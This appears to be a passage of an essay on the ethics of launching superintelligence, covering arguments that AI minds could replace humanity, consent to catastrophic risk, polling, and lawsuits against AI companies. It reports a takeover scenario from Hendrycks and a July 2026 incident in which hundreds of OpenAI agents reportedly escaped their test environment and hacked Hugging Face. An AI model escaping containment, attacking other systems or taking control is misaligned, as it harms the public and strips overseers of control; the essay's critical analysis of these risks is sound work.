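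People who die while AGI is delayed can't benefit from a later launch. This weakens the argument that uncertainty favours a longer wait because extinction is irreversible and people could always launch later.

### Minds that could replace people

Most of the lives in Bostrom's larger 2003 estimate are those of minds running on computers. By his figures, the supercluster could hold 10^15 times as many such minds as biological people. If some of those minds were AIs with good lives, a future without humans could still contain an enormous amount of happiness.

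Whether AI minds count affects what people mean by extinction. Bostrom defined an existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Torres points out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of similar moral status, even non-biological ones. So two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction can disagree about whether it would have happened if a superintelligence killed everyone and then thrived.

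Some people think AI should replace humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession".

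This argument is weak because evolution selects for whatever spreads, whether or not it is good. A deadly virus that outcompeted people would not deserve to inherit the Earth. Sutton's position is more defensible when he makes it depend on value. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, quotes Sutton as saying he thought human extinction would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be.

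A stronger case for counting AI minds rests on wellbeing. If pain matters because of how it feels, it should matter equally whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. AIs might get far more happiness than people from the same amount of energy, and there could be many more of them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and conclude that a world full of them could contain much more wellbeing than a world of humans. This argument depends on AIs having experiences, which nobody has established.

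### Hendrycks's attack

Hendrycks argues in an article published on 9 September 2026 that this reasoning endangers humanity because too many people at AI companies accept it. He is less worried by those who appeal to evolution, because most people find their view repellent, whereas utilitarians sound compassionate and so can argue for their view openly.

In AI Frontiers, he describes how the danger might arise even if nobody wants people to die. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. Utilitarians at a company might release an AI able to take over because they think human control would prevent an immense amount of future happiness. They might hope the AI would spare people, but accept the risk that it wouldn't.

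Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. A utilitarian would then give up only a ten-thousandth of the resources to keep humanity alive, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid eight billion deaths. Hendrycks replies that nobody could control the outcome so precisely, and that the proposed shares show which group utilitarians would favor if they had to choose between the two.

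There is little evidence about who holds these views. Hendrycks cites guesses by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca. Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and past work that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Those connections show little about what anyone believes, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

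Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised better objections in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One argued that a utilitarian can want people to survive and stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or fail to build a flourishing future. Another noted that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

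Hendrycks proposes that AIs follow a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others according to how closely connected they are. This fits the way parents feel about their children. But people often feel closer to those of their own race or sex, so one reader asked whether the theory would justify prejudice. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. The same reader complained that a table in the Eigenism paper seems to give a family dog about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

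### Barnett's dilemma for longtermists

Barnett doesn't want AI to replace people, and calls everyone dying horrifying. He argues that human extinction still wouldn't be an astronomical loss, because AIs could go on to build a valuable civilisation without humans. Longtermists therefore face a dilemma. If only existing people count, delaying AI means losing lives that medicine could save. If all possible minds count, AI minds should count too, and extinction by AI wouldn't destroy all the future's value. Either way, he thinks a small risk of extinction shouldn't automatically outweigh the benefits to people alive now.

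One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Barnett combines claims that need separate defences. It is reasonable to say that people shouldn't mistreat conscious AIs, or that the benefits of AI to living people exceed its risks, but neither claim makes it less bad for AI to kill everyone. To argue that it is less bad, Barnett has to count the happiness of the AIs that replace humans as compensation. The critic thought this came close to excusing genocide whenever the killers would be happier than their victims.

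Barnett suspects that many longtermists resist his argument because they care about humanity in particular and not just about wellbeing. He is probably right, but that preference is coherent, since a person can want their own family, culture or species to continue without believing that it produces more happiness than any possible replacement.

Even for someone who cares only about wellbeing, the argument requires the AI civilisation to be nearly as good as the alternative. Let v be the expected value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a future with aligned AI. In Binder's model, people should launch when the risk falls to δ/((r + δ)(1 − v)). The table uses the same case as before, with a launch risk of 20%, safety progress of 5% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%.

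| Expected value of a future without people | Best wait |
|---|---|
| −50%, because the AIs would suffer | 55 years |
| 0% | 46 years |
| 25% | 41 years |
| 50% | 33 years |
| 90% | 5 months |

Someone might give even odds that the AIs would be conscious and, if so, even odds that their lives would be as good as those in the aligned future rather than worth nothing. Then v is 25%, and the best wait falls only from 46 years to 41. Launching now would be justified only if v were above 90%.

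That would take remarkable confidence in a misaligned AI. As another reader of *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* argued, such an AI would not aim at anyone's wellbeing, including its own. It could fill the supercluster with machines that calculate digits of pi and feel nothing. Someone who wants AIs to flourish therefore also has a reason to wait until developers can choose an AI's goals. By then, developers may be able to create happy AIs without killing anyone.

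## Who may accept the risk for everyone

Whoever decides when to launch superintelligence makes that decision for everyone else too. Unlike a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation with the patient's consent, a company that launches superintelligence has asked almost none of the people whose lives it risks.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines a taxi ride with two members of your family. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The promised benefits were far greater than five minutes saved, but far more lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would be putting at risk.

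The jump is such a bad gamble that the example doesn't show how much asking matters. Suppose instead that you are dying and the hospital is across the bridge. You have a 20% chance of surviving if the driver waits and 50% if the driver jumps. Jumping is now the better gamble, but the driver should still ask you first. If you were unconscious, the driver might reasonably guess what you wanted, but most of the people AGI could put at risk are able to answer.

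### Whose limit counts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Aaronson's is 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure but says his own is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

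If each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, the one most willing to take risks decides for everyone. Suppose ten companies could each launch a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging the risk acceptable. The chance that at least one launches is then about 65%, even though each would probably refuse. This is a reason to want a collective decision even if every developer is honest and careful.

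### What would count as consent

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't carry over to projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, somebody would always use it, so requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. Such a rule would also have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we shouldn't call it informed consent if people can't opt out.

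Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He says this would take elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before the most momentous action in history. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and sees in this "a shockingly elitist mindset".

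Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He pointed out that his paper only weighed the consequences. He also said that the processes that decide the outcome would probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people with some influence might nudge the outcome.

This is hard to dispute as a prediction, because no institution exists that could ask the whole world, and companies are not waiting for one. But it doesn't settle whether a company may launch superintelligence. A company that does so decides the outcome, whereas a voter who writes to a senator only influences it slightly. People with influence could also use that influence to make the process more legitimate, for example by supporting a law requiring public approval before any launch.

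### People who never agreed to die

Requiring consent seems to favour the status quo. Nobody asks the people who die of disease and old age while AGI is delayed whether they would give up a possible cure to make others safer. A majority that refuses a launch also decides for the minority who would have accepted the risk.

Häggström could reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and most people agree that a doctor may not kill one patient to cure five. The reply is weaker when dying people want to take the risk and others stop them. A government that bans an experimental drug has to justify the ban to patients who have no other hope, even though it did not cause the disease.

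The objection is strongest against requiring more than a bare majority. If "solid" means 60%, people who want to launch could outnumber their opponents by 59 to 41 and still lose. In a simple majority vote between launching and waiting, neither side starts with an advantage. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are therefore a good argument against a high threshold, but not against asking people at all.

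The economist Nicholas Decker makes a different objection in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that people impose small risks of death on one another all the time, for instance by driving to work or passing on the flu, so endangering someone without permission can't always be wrong. He concludes that the argument must be settled with numbers.

A 10% launch risk is about 900 times an American's yearly risk of dying in traffic, which is roughly one in 9,000. Drivers also accept from others the same danger they impose, and voters can change the speed limit. Accepting ordinary driving therefore doesn't commit us to letting a few companies impose a far greater danger under rules they mostly write themselves.

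### How a selfish electorate would vote

Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch. The table applies his timing rule to one person at a time to show how the old and the young might vote if they cared only about how long they lived. It assumes that a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, that safety research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, and that a person's death rate doubles every eight years. The starting death rates are rough.

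| Voter's age | Yearly chance of dying | Would launch now if the risk is at or below | Preferred wait if the risk is 20% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15% | 0.7% | 15 years |
| 42 | 0.3% | 2% | 11 years |
| 70 | 2% | 15% | 18 months |
| 80 | 5% | 32% | None |
| 90 | 15% | 58% | None |

About half of the world's adults are under 42, so if everyone voted for the date that suited them best, launching in about 11 years would beat any other date. The launch risk would by then have fallen to about 6%. In Bostrom's basic model, which overestimates early deaths, the best wait in the same case is only eight months.

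About 60% of today's 80-year-olds would die during those 11 years. A vote gives their interests no extra weight, although they need a cure most urgently. Giving priority to the worst off, as Bostrom argues for, would mean overruling the majority here. On the other hand, children have the most to lose from a failed launch and can't vote. Roughly 30% of the world's people are under 18, and counting them would lengthen the wait.

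The options on the ballot could matter more than who votes. With a launch risk of 20%, launching now offers everyone 1,120 expected years, while even a 30-year-old might have only 50 years left without superintelligence. If the choice were between now and never, all five voters in the table would choose now. If the ballot also offered a launch in 11 years, the two youngest would prefer to wait, and so would most of the world's adults. A company could therefore win a majority for a launch that most voters would rather postpone, by saying that the only alternative to its plan is no superintelligence.

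Poor people have shorter lives on average and could gain more from abundance, so they have reason to accept a higher risk if the benefits reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. A farmer in Malawi and an AI executive in San Francisco would face the same chance of extinction, but the executive could be much surer of sharing the rewards.

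Real people might also vote quite differently from the selfish voters in the table. They care about their relatives, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, as Bostrom points out, and some misunderstand their own interests. Häggström thinks overriding people's stated wishes on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want would be paternalistic. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people much longer lives.

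### What Americans say when asked

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

| View of the speed of AI development in the United States | Share of adults |
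|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% |
| About right | 27% |
| Too slow | 8% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast (76% to 54%). In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

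In September 2026, the CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

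These results are compatible, because someone can want better AI, delivered more slowly, without wanting any company to build a superintelligence. The CBS result also resembles what the selfish voters in the table would choose, but this may be a coincidence, because many people want AI to slow down for other reasons. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job, so he might object even to perfectly safe AI.

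The polls are therefore good evidence that the American public hasn't consented to the present pace, but weak evidence about what risk it would accept. To measure that, a pollster would have to state both a risk and a benefit, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 95% chance of an end to ageing. Häggström guesses that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than accept even 1%. People who are seriously ill might well answer differently.

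Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them agreed to a launch, they would fall far short of the majority Häggström asks for.

Americans also have no obvious way to turn their opinions into a decision. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation, so the election may change policy. But voters were choosing between candidates on many issues at once, so the election was not the informed vote on AI risk that Häggström wants.

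### Asking the courts to decide

MIRI's proposed treaty would give the decision to governments. Some people have instead turned to the courts, which can act without a new law.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

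They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
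- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is presumably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers.

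Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

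These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish its size. Amodei's 25% is his estimate of the chance that things go really badly, which includes outcomes other than extinction. If the nonprofits win mainly because executives spoke frankly, other executives may learn to say less about the risks, leaving the public less able to give informed consent.

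The hacking claims are based on events that have already happened, so a judge may find them easier to assess than a forecast about superintelligence. The nonprofits cite an attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company. They also cite later incidents involving an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police. But a judge could respond to such incidents by ordering better containment, without banning AGI.

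As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response. Even if the nonprofits won, a California court couldn't stop a company in China.

State officials have asked for narrower orders, all against OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the first two in the table.

| Who sued | When | What they want |
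|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026, with a further request in September | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | October 2026 | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| California | 15 November 2026 | Civil penalties and a court order over OpenAI's testing practices |

Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it was willing to work with the states on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable point if a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, but it does not excuse weak safeguards.

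California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, focuses on the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The same principle would apply to a launch that endangered everyone, but a judge doesn't have to decide how likely extinction is to rule on his case.

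The companies could also get into legal trouble for being too cautious. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. If that suit succeeds, companies may need a government's permission before they slow down together.
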